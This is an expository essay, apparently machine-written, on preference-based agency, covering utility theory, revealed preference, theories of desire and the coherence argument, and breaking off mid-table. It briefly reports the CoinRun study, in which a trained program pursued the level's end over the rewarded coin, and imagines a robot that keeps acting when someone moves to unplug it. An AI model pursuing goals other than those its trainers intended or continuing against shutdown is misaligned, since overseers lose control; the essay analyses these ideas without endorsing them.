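# Preference-based agency: what it means for a system to want things and act on those wants

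## The question and the two-part definition

Preference-based agency is the view that a system is an agent if it prefers some outcomes to others and those preferences shape what it does. Decision theorists, philosophers of action and AI researchers use versions of this idea, and no single paper is the definitive source. A noise filter and a chess program illustrate the intended distinction between agents and other systems.

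Suppose an engineer has a run of jumpy sensor readings and needs a smoother version. A common remedy is the moving average filter, which, as the online textbook *DSP Guide* explains in *Moving Average Filters*, produces each point of its output by averaging several points of its input. A five-point filter working in real time adds the latest five readings and divides by five:

y(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2) + x(t−3) + x(t−4)] / 5

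The method is crude but effective. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so a 100-point filter cuts it by a factor of ten, according to *DSP Guide*.

A chess program takes in a position and outputs a move. Stockfish, a free program stronger than any human player, chooses a move by playing candidate moves forward on an internal board, together with the opponent's best replies. It assigns a value to the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best value the opponent cannot prevent. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second.

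Both programs turn inputs into outputs by arithmetic. Yet people who watch the chess program readily say that it wants the queen or is trying to trap the king, and hardly anyone talks that way about the filter. This may be only a habit of speech, encouraged by the fact that chess programs are complicated and beat us, or the chess program may really have something that the filter lacks. The answer matters a good deal, at least in public discussion of AI. *Quanta Magazine*, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), traced the fear of AI to the thought that it might desire things, not to how much it knows.

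### Systems, policies and outcomes

A *system* is anything with a boundary that inputs and outputs cross. Everything beyond the boundary is the system's *environment*. An *outcome* is a way the world may turn out, and it differs from the output that helps bring it about. In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) give the example of a program that keeps a household supplied with toilet paper. The program may issue a command to buy twelve rolls at $2.10, but the store may have run out or the price may have changed. The command is the output, and a full cupboard is the outcome, which also depends on the environment.

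A *policy* is the rule by which a system's inputs so far determine its next output. With x for inputs and y for outputs, the system's history at time t consists of every input up to and including t and every output before t:

h(t) = (x(0), …, x(t); y(0), …, y(t−1))

A policy π then gives the next output, y(t) = π(h(t)). If the policy is random, π gives a probability for each possible output instead of a single output. Poole and Mackworth call the non-random kind a "transduction".

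Their shopping program follows a policy of this sort. If the household has fewer than five dozen rolls and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days, the program buys four dozen. Otherwise, if fewer than a dozen rolls remain, it buys a dozen. In all other cases it buys nothing. The 20-day moving average in this rule is itself a noise filter, and it fits the formula y(t) = π(h(t)) as well as the whole program does. So does a rock, if we count pushes as its inputs and movements as its outputs. Having a policy is therefore not enough to make something an agent.

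### The two conditions

The preference-based definition adds two requirements:

1. *The preference condition.* The system ranks outcomes: at least one outcome stands above another for it.
2. *The shaping condition.* The system's outputs are as they are because of where they lead in that ranking.

A ranking alone does not make an agent. *Desire* (2009), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes creatures imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson, which can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act. Some might be people with severe neurological injuries, and others beings born without any capacity for action. Such a creature may prefer warmth to cold, but it never acts on that preference, so we would not call it an agent with respect to temperature.

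In the converse case, the shaping condition cannot strictly hold, because it refers to a ranking. But an output can still depend on where it leads without a preference for that outcome. Dennis Stampe's example, also in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, through nerves, serves that way. The thought of the double fault helps to cause the serve, but the player does not want it and ranks it below nearly everything else that could happen on the court. For agency, the outcome has to influence the output through its place in the ranking.

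Much of the weight falls on the word "because". Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and settles on a reef, with a grain of sand that a current tosses about. The two may trace much the same path, so the path by itself does not tell us whether anything shaped it in the relevant way. One way to make the requirement exact comes from the philosopher Christian List's work on difference-making causes. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action when two statements are true:

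- without that state, the person would not perform the action;
- with that state, in other similar circumstances, the person would perform it.

My intention to vote yes causes my arm to go up in this sense, since without the intention my arm would stay down, and with it my arm would go up at other meetings too. Similarly, a machine's preference causes its output if a different ranking would change the output and the same ranking would produce the same kind of output in similar situations. This reading of "because" suits accounts that treat a preference as an inner state. It is harder to explain "because" on accounts that treat a preference as a pattern in behaviour, since a pattern does not obviously cause the behaviour that makes it up.

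### A family of definitions

Poole and Mackworth use "agent" for anything that acts in an environment, including a worm, a lamp and a corporation. They use the narrower term "purposive agents" for those that "prefer some states of the world to other states" and act to try to reach the states they prefer most. The two parts of this description match the preference condition and the shaping condition, in that order. Poole and Mackworth group everything non-purposive under the name "nature", which in the first edition of their textbook explicitly included wind and gravity.

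They add that an agent need not know its preferences explicitly, and that the preferences are often those of its designer. They also call purposiveness "a modeling assumption that may, or may not, be appropriate". Someone planning a drug search may find it useful to model the sniffer dog as purposive, while someone for whom the dog is just part of the surroundings may not need to. This approach is convenient for engineers, but it leaves open whether the dog has preferences when nobody is modelling it.

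In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung uses nearly the same wording, saying that agents "have preferences or wants and sometimes behave based on them". Dung treats this as interchangeable with the capacity to pursue goals, and calls it goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed in the minimal sense if it aims for certain states of its own body or environment in many different situations and maintains them despite disturbances. "Aims for" implies little about the system's psychology. It means that we can better predict, understand or control the system by ascribing the goal to it. Dung takes this idea from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. A pocket calculator is not goal-directed in this sense because there is no state it keeps seeking out, so describing it as having the goal of correct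 sums adds nothing to our predictions.

Dung also defines a more demanding grade of goal-directedness, which depends on how a system selects its actions. The system must represent separately how valuable various outcomes are and how its actions bear on them, and must combine the two to work out the expected value of each action:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, V(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A creature of habit has only a stored value for each action in each situation, learned from past results, and no separate record of the outcomes that made the action worth taking. Dung allows that habits still show preferences between states of the world. They are just less directly sensitive to those states.

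In Dung's account, agency has five dimensions, of which goal-directedness is the basic one. The others are autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A robot that selects its movements at random might start itself up and knock things over without human help, but Dung would deny that it is an agent because it has no goal for these abilities to serve.

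Other definitions in the family differ mainly over what a preference is. List defines desires as representations, either of a target state or of a ranking of states. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also treats preferences as internal states, which steer behaviour toward particular ends even after a disturbance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) deliberately leaves inner states out and defines agency as observable behaviour that keeps steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. An older definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, cited in *Active Inference* (2026), lists pro-activeness among four marks of an artificial agent and contrasts it with mere reaction. All of these definitions describe an agent's behaviour as organised around some outcome, but they differ on what one has to find in a machine to show that it has a preference.

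### Three senses of "want"

That disagreement carries over to the everyday word "want". In the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example, when Nora wants tea, she typically makes herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the urge to, finds the thought of tea pleasant, and her thoughts keep returning to it. In people these things usually occur together, so one word serves for all of them. It is useful to separate three senses of the word.

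*Felt desire* is the experience of wanting something, such as the urge for tea, pleasure at the thought of it, and displeasure at having none. Only a conscious being can want anything in this sense.

*Wanting as an inner state with a role* is whatever state inside a system combines with its information about the world to produce action. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account of this kind, which picks out desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling".

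*Wanting in the behavioural sense* is steering persistently toward an outcome despite obstacles, with nothing implied about feeling or about the machinery within.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses an example that helps distinguish the senses of wanting. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose characters each run on a language model with a written memory. The researchers gave one character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. This is wanting in the behavioural sense, since little besides the party connects the day's conversations. The character's files also contain a sentence stating the goal, which the program feeds into its planning, so that sentence is a good candidate for an inner state with the right role.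 Neither the conversations nor the files establish whether the character felt anything about the party.

People, too, can want something in one sense but not in others. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw switched off, though he saw nothing good in having it on. He would want the radios on in the behavioural sense but in hardly any other.

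Different claims about AI need different senses of "want", and many arguments go wrong by switching between them. Forecasts of what a system will do need only the behavioural sense. So does Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that capable AIs will come to want things. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mean that such an AI will behave as though it wants things, and they leave open whether it will feel anything. The title of a 2025 blog post in reply, *Computers Don't Want*, need not contradict their claim, since a machine could steer events without feeling desire.

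Someone who explains a system's action by saying it wanted a certain outcome, or who says that engineers could find its goal by looking inside it, is claiming that the system has an inner state with the right role.

Claims about welfare are less clear-cut because they depend on which view of a good life one accepts. If only pleasant experience counts, and pleasure is a feeling, then an AI's wants matter to its welfare only if it can feel. If a life goes well when its desires are satisfied, feeling may not be necessary, though some versions of this view require more than behaviour. Chris Heathwood, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, holds that only things a person finds genuinely appealing count, which would exclude Quinn's radios. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an artificial agent might meet even this standard without consciousness, if its disposition to act came from reasoning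 toward its basic goals. That may not capture what "appealing" means. Dung holds that minimal goal-directedness is necessary but not sufficient for any moral status grounded in agency.

### Six test cases

We should judge a definition of agency by how well it handles particular systems. Six systems, ranging from very simple to very complicated, test different parts of the two conditions.

| System | Inputs | Outputs | Outcome someone might say it wants |
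|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | pushes, heat, gravity | movement, warmth | to lie at the bottom of the hill |
| Thermostat | room temperature | heater on or off | a room at the set temperature |
| Noise filter | raw readings | averaged readings | a clean signal |
| Image classifier | the pixels of a picture | a label such as "cat" | a correct label |
| Game-playing program | the position on the board | a move | a win |
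| Language model | the text so far | the next piece of text | an accurate prediction, a satisfied user or a finished task |

The last column records only what someone might be tempted to say. Few people would be tempted to call the rock an agent, so a definition that counts it as one needs a justification. People have long argued about the thermostat because it is about as simple as a device can be while still responding to the results of what it does. The image classifier is far more complex than the noise filter, but it only labels pictures, so comparing the two helps separate complexity from wanting. A game-playing program such as Stockfish explicitly ranks positions, but its world is a board, and a preference about positions on a board may not be a preference about the world.

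The language model is the hardest of the six to judge. There are several rival candidates for the outcome it might want, and the sentence "I want to help" is one more output that needs explaining. The verdict can also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. A bare model that continues a text has different inputs and outputs from a Smallville character built from a model, a memory and a planning routine, so a verdict on one does not automatically apply to the other.

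## Preferences, utilities and desires

The preference condition requires a system to rank outcomes. Decision theorists have the most exact account of what such a ranking is, and they build it from one comparison. Write A ≽ B for "the chooser finds A at least as good as B". Preference and indifference then follow by definition:

- *Preference*: A ≻ B when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- *Indifference*: A ∼ B when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

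A ranking is *complete* if it covers every pair, so that A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) for any two outcomes. Real people's rankings have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. This person may not be indifferent. An indifferent person would prefer either outcome if it were made slightly better, say by sparing one small tomb at Giza, but many people still could not decide.

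A ranking is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, but a collector who saw the scheme coming might refuse the first one. Sensible people can also violate transitivity. Take 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, starting with an unsweetened cup. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

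Completeness and transitivity therefore describe an ideal chooser. The preference condition is much weaker, since it requires only that a creature prefer one outcome to another. A creature can meet it even if its preferences have gaps and cycles, as most people's do.

### From rankings to numbers

If a ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, we can represent it by a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number so that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters. For someone who ranks tea over coffee over water, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 1,000, 2 and 1. If there are infinitely many outcomes, such a function may not exist. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) mentions lexicographic preferences as a kind that no utility function can represent. Someone who ranks holidays by sunshine, and considers price only to break exact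 ties, has such preferences.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained more informative numbers in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by considering preferences between lotteries. The lottery pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

1. *Completeness.* The chooser can compare any two lotteries.
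2. *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. *Continuity.* If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which M ∼ pL + (1−p)N.
4. *Independence.* For any lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Continuity means that no prospect is so good or so bad that long enough odds could not offset it. Independence means that mixing the same extra prospect into both sides makes no difference to which side is better. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

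L ≽ M if and only if Σ P(o | L) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | M) · u(o)

where each sum runs over all outcomes o. In other words, the chooser ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The axioms fix u except for its zero point and its unit, so a·u + b serves equally well for any positive a and any b.

Suppose someone ranks tea over coffee over water, and is indifferent between coffee for sure and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of water. We are free to choose the zero and the unit, so let u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0. Then

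u(coffee) = 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7

We can use this number to predict choices we have not yet observed. Suppose the same person must choose between a fair coin toss for coffee or water and a 0.4 chance of tea, with water otherwise. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35 and the other lottery has 0.4, so this person should take the chance of tea.

On every permitted scale, coffee lies seven tenths of the way from water to tea, as measured by the risks this person would take. It does not follow that coffee is 70% as good as tea, because that percentage changes with the scale. If water is at 20 and tea is at 120, coffee is at 90, which is 75% of 120.

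People do not always choose as the axioms require. The economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953 that shows this. In the first, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an outcome that both options give with 89% probability, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so the independence axiom rules out this pair of preferences. People who choose this way still have preferences, but no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes them.

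Even when the axioms hold, we cannot infer from the theorem how the chooser makes choices. Earlier economists held that people prefer X to Y because X gives them more pleasure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from the preferences and derived the utility function as a summary of them. The tea drinker need not have the number 0.7 in their head, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation. Stockfish does compute values for positions and use them to pick its moves, but we know this from its code, not from the theorem. The theorem also does not limit how finely we may describe outcomes, which is why some critics say that every behaviour fits some utility function.

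### Patterns of choice and states of mind

If utility numbers only summarise preferences, we still need to know what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, because he thought economics should not rest on a quantity nobody could measure. Roughly, a person reveals a preference for X over Y by choosing X when Y is also available. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of consistent choices and use it to predict further ones. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates this useful technique from the stronger claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choice. The stronger claim is the *behavioural reading* of preference.

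This sense of preference is attractive because we can apply it to anything that chooses, including a machine whose workings nobody understands. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* allows only this sense for machines, plants and institutions, on the ground that they lack states of mind.

The standard objection is that choices reveal preferences only if we make assumptions about beliefs. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste. We might infer that Sam loves wasabi, but Sam thought it was avocado cream. Sam's choice could be explained by a taste for wasabi and a true belief about what was on the spoon, or by a taste for avocado and a false belief, and these explanations lead to different predictions once Sam reads the label. Economists who study consumers can often ignore the problem because their models assume that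 buyers know what they are buying, but that is also an assumption about beliefs. Korinek and Balwit suggest that, in a given environment, we can translate freely between an agent's goals and its actions. Sam's case shows that inferring goals from actions also requires knowing what the agent believes. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommended that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether.

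Another objection is that the behavioural reading prevents preferences from explaining choices. If my preference for the vegetarian dish is just my choosing it, then, as Beck points out, saying that I chose the dish because I preferred it amounts to saying that I chose it because I chose it. A defender of the behavioural reading can answer that the preference is a pattern over many meals, and that it is informative to learn that tonight's choice belongs to it, much as it is to learn that a lump of sugar dissolved because it is soluble. But this explains little, because it leaves out whatever in the person produces the pattern, which the word "because" in the shaping condition seems to require.

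On the *mentalist reading*, a preference is a mental state that helps explain choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this view with the example of Franz, who walks into Starbucks and leaves with a cappuccino. His desire for coffee and his belief that Starbucks had some explain what he did. Dietrich and List consider these states as real as electrons, which we also cannot observe directly. They add that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and economists can likewise study choices to learn about minds.

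Opponents of the mentalist reading have long complained that it adds an unnecessary inference from behavior to something hidden. Thoma worries more specifically that preferences in economic models may not correspond to any state in a person's mind. In her example, someone drinks coffee on Monday because she prefers the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To find a consistent preference in this, an economist has to describe the options very finely, as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". The person's actual motives, a taste for coffee and a wish to be calm, do not look like a ranking of such options.

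Beck replies that the mentalist can be a *functionalist*, who identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does in combination with other states. This view does not require a separate entry in the brain for each option, and anything that plays the right role counts, whatever it is made of. Functionalism also weakens the encyclopedia's reason for treating machines separately. Whether a machine has preferences in the mentalist sense would then depend on what happens inside that machine.

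### Goals, rewards and likings

Preferences, goals, rewards and desires are related, but a system can have one without another. People who write about AI often use the four terms interchangeably.

A *goal* is a crude ranking: it places outcomes that reach it above outcomes that do not, and ranks the outcomes within each group equally. The *Preference* section of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents separates achievement goals, which must hold at the end, from maintenance goals, which must hold throughout. A robot might have the achievement goal of fetching two cups of coffee and a banana, and the maintenance goal of not hurting anyone on the way. Goals are not enough when desirable things conflict and each can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a doctor weighing suffering, length of life, cost and the risk of a lawsuit needs a ranking that allows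 trade-offs.

A desire concerns one thing, whereas a preference compares two. A patient may prefer tablets to an injection and desire neither. Still, anyone who desires something normally prefers having it to not having it, other things being equal.

*Liking* is taking pleasure in a thing when one has it. In *Wanting and Affect*, the philosopher Neil Roughley gives the example of Jock, who takes cold showers because he thinks they will keep him healthy. Roughley points out that Jock wants his shower as a means to something else and need not expect any pleasure from it. Jock may or may not come to enjoy cold showers.

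*Reward*, in machine learning, is a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that fix a system's policy π. After the system has responded to the history h with the output y and received the reward r, one of the simplest training rules changes θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(y | h)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | h) is the direction in which changing θ makes y more likely, and α is a small step size. A high reward makes the output more likely in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The reward only scales the adjustment. The rule does not give the system any information about r or any tendency to seek it, and after training the system can run without anyone computing a reward.

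A trained system can therefore pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the far right. If it wanted anything in the behavioural sense, it wanted to reach the end of the level. Another system might come to aim at reward itself, especially if it learns to predict reward, but we would need evidence about that system to say so.

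### Action-based and reward-based theories of desire

The most widely held theory in philosophy explains desire by action. Lauria and Deonna (2017) call it the field's main dogma in their introduction to *The Nature of Desire*, and name Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith among its proponents. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This counts too much as desire, because a man who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. A better version, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* credits to Smith, includes beliefs: to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On Stalnaker's similar version, a person desires what their actions would tend to achieve if their beliefs were true. This gives the right answer about Sam and the wasabi, because if the paste had been avocado cream, as Sam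 believed, eating it would have given Sam a mouthful of avocado.

The improved theory still has to deal with Stampe's nervous tennis player, whose belief causes a fault. Some philosophers respond by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. This excludes the player's belief, because causing faults is not the function of beliefs. Others doubt that only desires can move us. If judging that I ought to attend a school meeting can get me there by itself, then a disposition to act is not unique to desire. People also seem to desire things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born.

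Timothy Schroeder bases his theory on the brain's reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine. On the standard neuroscientific picture, as Lauria and Deonna describe it, the brain anticipates some reward, say a banana, and compares it with the reward it actually gets. The difference is the prediction error:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

A positive error strengthens the behaviour that led up to it. For Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. Desiring tea consists in having a brain that treats tea as a reward. The action and pleasure that usually accompany the desire are effects of it. This easily explains how a tired parent can do less for a child without wanting the child's welfare any less. It also means that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires as long as it could represent things and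 learn in the right way, which many people will find hard to believe.

Carolyn Morillo, another philosopher, identified activity in the same brain system with pleasure. Work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge is evidence against this view. Rats without a working dopamine system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes. They lick their lips when sugar is put in their mouths, although they will not go and get it. Berridge concludes that wanting and liking have partly separate mechanisms in the brain, and that dopamine mainly serves wanting. This suggests that we should not infer what a creature wants from what it likes, or the reverse.

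Schroeder's theory identifies desires by what drives reward-based learning, but it is consistent with the distinction between reward and goal, as CoinRun helps to show. Schroeder's condition is about a learner that uses its own representations to produce its learning signal. The CoinRun program did not use any representation of the coin in this way. Separate training software detected the coin and adjusted the program's numbers. The program and its training software together would come closer to meeting the condition, and this combined system would count the coin as a reward. On an action-based theory, by contrast, the best candidate for what the program wants is the far end of the level.

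### The Weather Watchers

The two theories also conflict over Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot act. *Mental Reality* (1994) describes them as intelligent beings rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have beliefs, emotions and desires, but they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. One of them might hope all morning for sun and feel let down when it rains. If such a creature is possible, then desiring something cannot consist in a disposition to act.

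Some defenders of the action-based theory deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that people desire something only if there is at least one kind of action that they do not think useless for bringing it about. By this standard, a Weather Watcher can wish for sun but not desire it. But ordinary people also seem to desire things they think they can do nothing about. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) describes a man whose close friend has written a paper on the chemistry of a distant planet. He wants his friend to be right, so he wants the planet to be as the paper describes it, though he can do nothing about the planet and would not otherwise care. A bereaved person who longs to have someone back can do nothing about it either, and it would be odd to deny that this longing is a desire. Defenders of the theory could call all these states wishes,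 but that would protect the theory only through a choice of words.

Döring and Eker also conclude that nobody desires what they believe they already have. The blog Atheist Ethicist objects that a desire would then vanish whenever we thought it was satisfied and reappear when we found that it was not. A desire may instead persist while it has no effect on what we do, just as a magnetic field persists when no compass is there to register it. The comparison is less helpful for the Weather Watchers, whose desires would never affect their actions. Atheist Ethicist grants that they could have desires but sees no reason why we would ever attribute any to them. That is fair for outside observers, but a Weather Watcher could presumably learn of its own desires from its hopes and disappointments.

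A more promising reply is that the Weather Watchers do have a disposition to act, but circumstances never trigger it. If a Weather Watcher had limbs and believed that a certain dance would bring out the sun, perhaps it would dance. Strawson answers that we may not count a change that turns a thing into an agent as a trigger of its dispositions. Otherwise, in Milligan's illustration, a heap of the right chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone organised it into a music lover. At most, Strawson says, the Weather Watchers have a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, Smith (1998) dismissed this distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*.

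Milligan wants a stricter rule, which would also exclude changes in a person's beliefs about which actions would work as triggers for a disposition. He argues that a looser rule leads to absurd claims about character, such as that Gandhi had a murderous disposition because he would have tried to kill people if he had come to think it desirable. But that example involves a change in what Gandhi thinks good, so it does not support excluding changes in beliefs about means. Such changes normally trigger people to act on ordinary desires. A woman who wants a mango will go to whichever shop she learns has one, and this readiness is what Smith means by a disposition. Milligan's stricter rule therefore assumes much of what he needs to prove.

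Strawson's own rule does not have this fault, so the dispute is about whether a Weather Watcher is more like the heap of chemicals or a paralysed person. Milligan accepts that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act but cannot carry them out. Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have no such dispositions. The two sides disagree about whether a mind could lose every tendency toward action and keep its desires intact, and the thought experiment alone does not settle that question.

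Maria Alvarez offers a compromise, which Lauria and Deonna summarise. She agrees that a desire is a disposition but says it can show itself in words, anticipated pleasure and other inner states as well as in action. A Weather Watcher's hopes and disappointments would then be enough for it to have desires. Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and Roughley uses Strawson's thought experiment to challenge this. If we can imagine creatures that want things without acting, Roughley argues, we can also imagine "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too. They still set standards for the weather and note when the weather meets them. Roughley thinks the core of wanting is this standard-setting, which one might express as "let it be sunny", though he admits that we might not call it wanting in everyday speech.

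Roughley's version seems to remove too much. An image classifier that sorts photographs of the sky into "as required" and "not as required" also compares the weather with a standard. Roughley would say the classifier has no beliefs, and that wanting depends on the capacity to believe. But a creature could have beliefs and sort the weather into two classes without caring which class today falls into. Without action, feeling or learning, it is hard to find anything that makes one class the one the creature wants.

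Strawson's original Weather Watchers are better candidates for having desires, because the sun affects how they feel. If they are possible, they meet the preference condition but fail the shaping condition, so a system can desire something without the desire shaping any output. The two-part definition allows for this because it does not count such creatures as agents. Strawson's rule about triggers likewise treats them as things that would first have to become agents. Döring and Eker's view is harder to fit with the definition, because if nothing can desire without some prospect of acting, the two conditions are not fully independent. On the behavioural reading, the Weather Watchers have no preferences, because they never choose anything.

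## Can anything be described as wanting something?

On the behavioural reading, a preference is a pattern of choice, so we can look for preferences in anything that chooses. But we may always find them, because every policy produces some pattern, and a short mathematical argument appears to show that every pattern fits some utility function. If so, even rocks and noise filters have preferences, and the preference condition excludes nothing.

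The argument has three premises:

1. A system meets the preference condition if its behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Every system has a policy.
3. Every policy maximises some utility function.

It follows that every system meets the preference condition. Premise 1 is the behavioural reading at its most permissive, and premise 2 holds even for a rock. Premise 3 sounds like the one to doubt, but its proof takes only a few lines. Let π be a policy with no randomness in it, and let H be a complete history, meaning all the inputs and outputs of a system's run from beginning to end. Define

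U(H) = 1 if y(t) = π(h(t)) at every time t, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces a history worth 1, whatever inputs the environment sends. No history is worth more than 1, so π maximises U. If a policy departs from π in a situation that has some chance of arising, its expected utility is lower. For a random policy, we can assign 1 to every history in which each output is one the policy might produce. The policy then maximises utility, but so does any other policy that produces only those outputs.

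### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot stands in a corner and twitches its left arm, then its right, then its left again, regardless of its inputs. Over three steps there are eight possible sequences of left and right twitches. The function U gives 1 to left–right–left and 0 to the other seven, so the robot always gets the highest possible score. If someone walks over to unplug it, the robot keeps twitching, because that is still the behavior that maximizes U.

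*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a similar creature, Alex, which twitches on the ground. We could say that Alex just wants to make "the right twitch in each detailed, history-indexed situation", that it wants the universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included, or that it is indifferent between all outcomes.

The last description matches a known result in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer rewards from behaviour. If the reward is zero for every action in every situation, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and cite Ng and Russell (2000) for the broader problem that the same behaviour fits many rewards.

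A system that is indifferent to everything fails the preference condition, so the zero reward is not a problem for that condition. The function U is more of a problem because it ranks some histories above others.

Still, U is an odd account of what anyone wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges, and contrasts a reasonable utility function, on which an apple is worth more than an orange, with a degenerate one, which gives 1 only to this exact sequence of purchases. Both functions fit what the person bought. But if the shop runs out of apples, the degenerate function ranks all the remaining purchases equally, so it doesn't predict what the shopper will do. Likewise, we cannot write down U for the robot until we know what the robot does in every situation.

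### What counts as an outcome

The construction works because U is defined over whole histories, which include the system's own outputs. An outcome was supposed to be distinct from the output that helps bring it about. If the output is part of the outcome, a system can achieve what it "wants" by doing whatever it does.

With coarser outcomes, premise 3 is false. Suppose someone strictly picks A over B, B over C and C over A. A utility function over A, B and C would need

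u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible. But now suppose we count each choice situation as part of the outcome, and write A|B for getting A when the alternative was B. There are six such outcomes. If we give 1 to A|B, B|C and C|A, and 0 to B|A, C|B and A|C, then the chooser picks the outcome worth 1 every time. The cycle has vanished because A|B and A|C are now different things, and nothing stops them from having different values.

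This looks like cheating, but banning all such fine descriptions would rule out some sensible ones. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. If outcomes are only places, the traveller has paid to end up where they started, but if outcomes are histories, they have paid for a visit they wanted. We have other evidence that the traveller values the visit, such as the museum tickets, whereas our only reason to distinguish A|B from A|C is that doing so rescues the utility function. Telling the two cases apart takes a judgement about what people can sensibly care about, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply.

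### Money pumps and the coherence argument

Many writers on AI have thought that we can predict goal-directedness from the axioms of expected utility all the same, at least for capable systems. Their reasoning, often called the *coherence argument*, has four steps:

1. A chooser that violates the axioms is exploitable: someone can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
2. Exploitable choosers lose out, or else they, their makers or their training correct the fault.
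3. So capable systems will look like expected utility maximisers.
4. So capable systems will be goal-directed.

The stamp collector lost only thirty cents, but a money pump can keep running until the money is gone. Suppose the cyclic chooser starts with A and $100 and pays $1 for each swap.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
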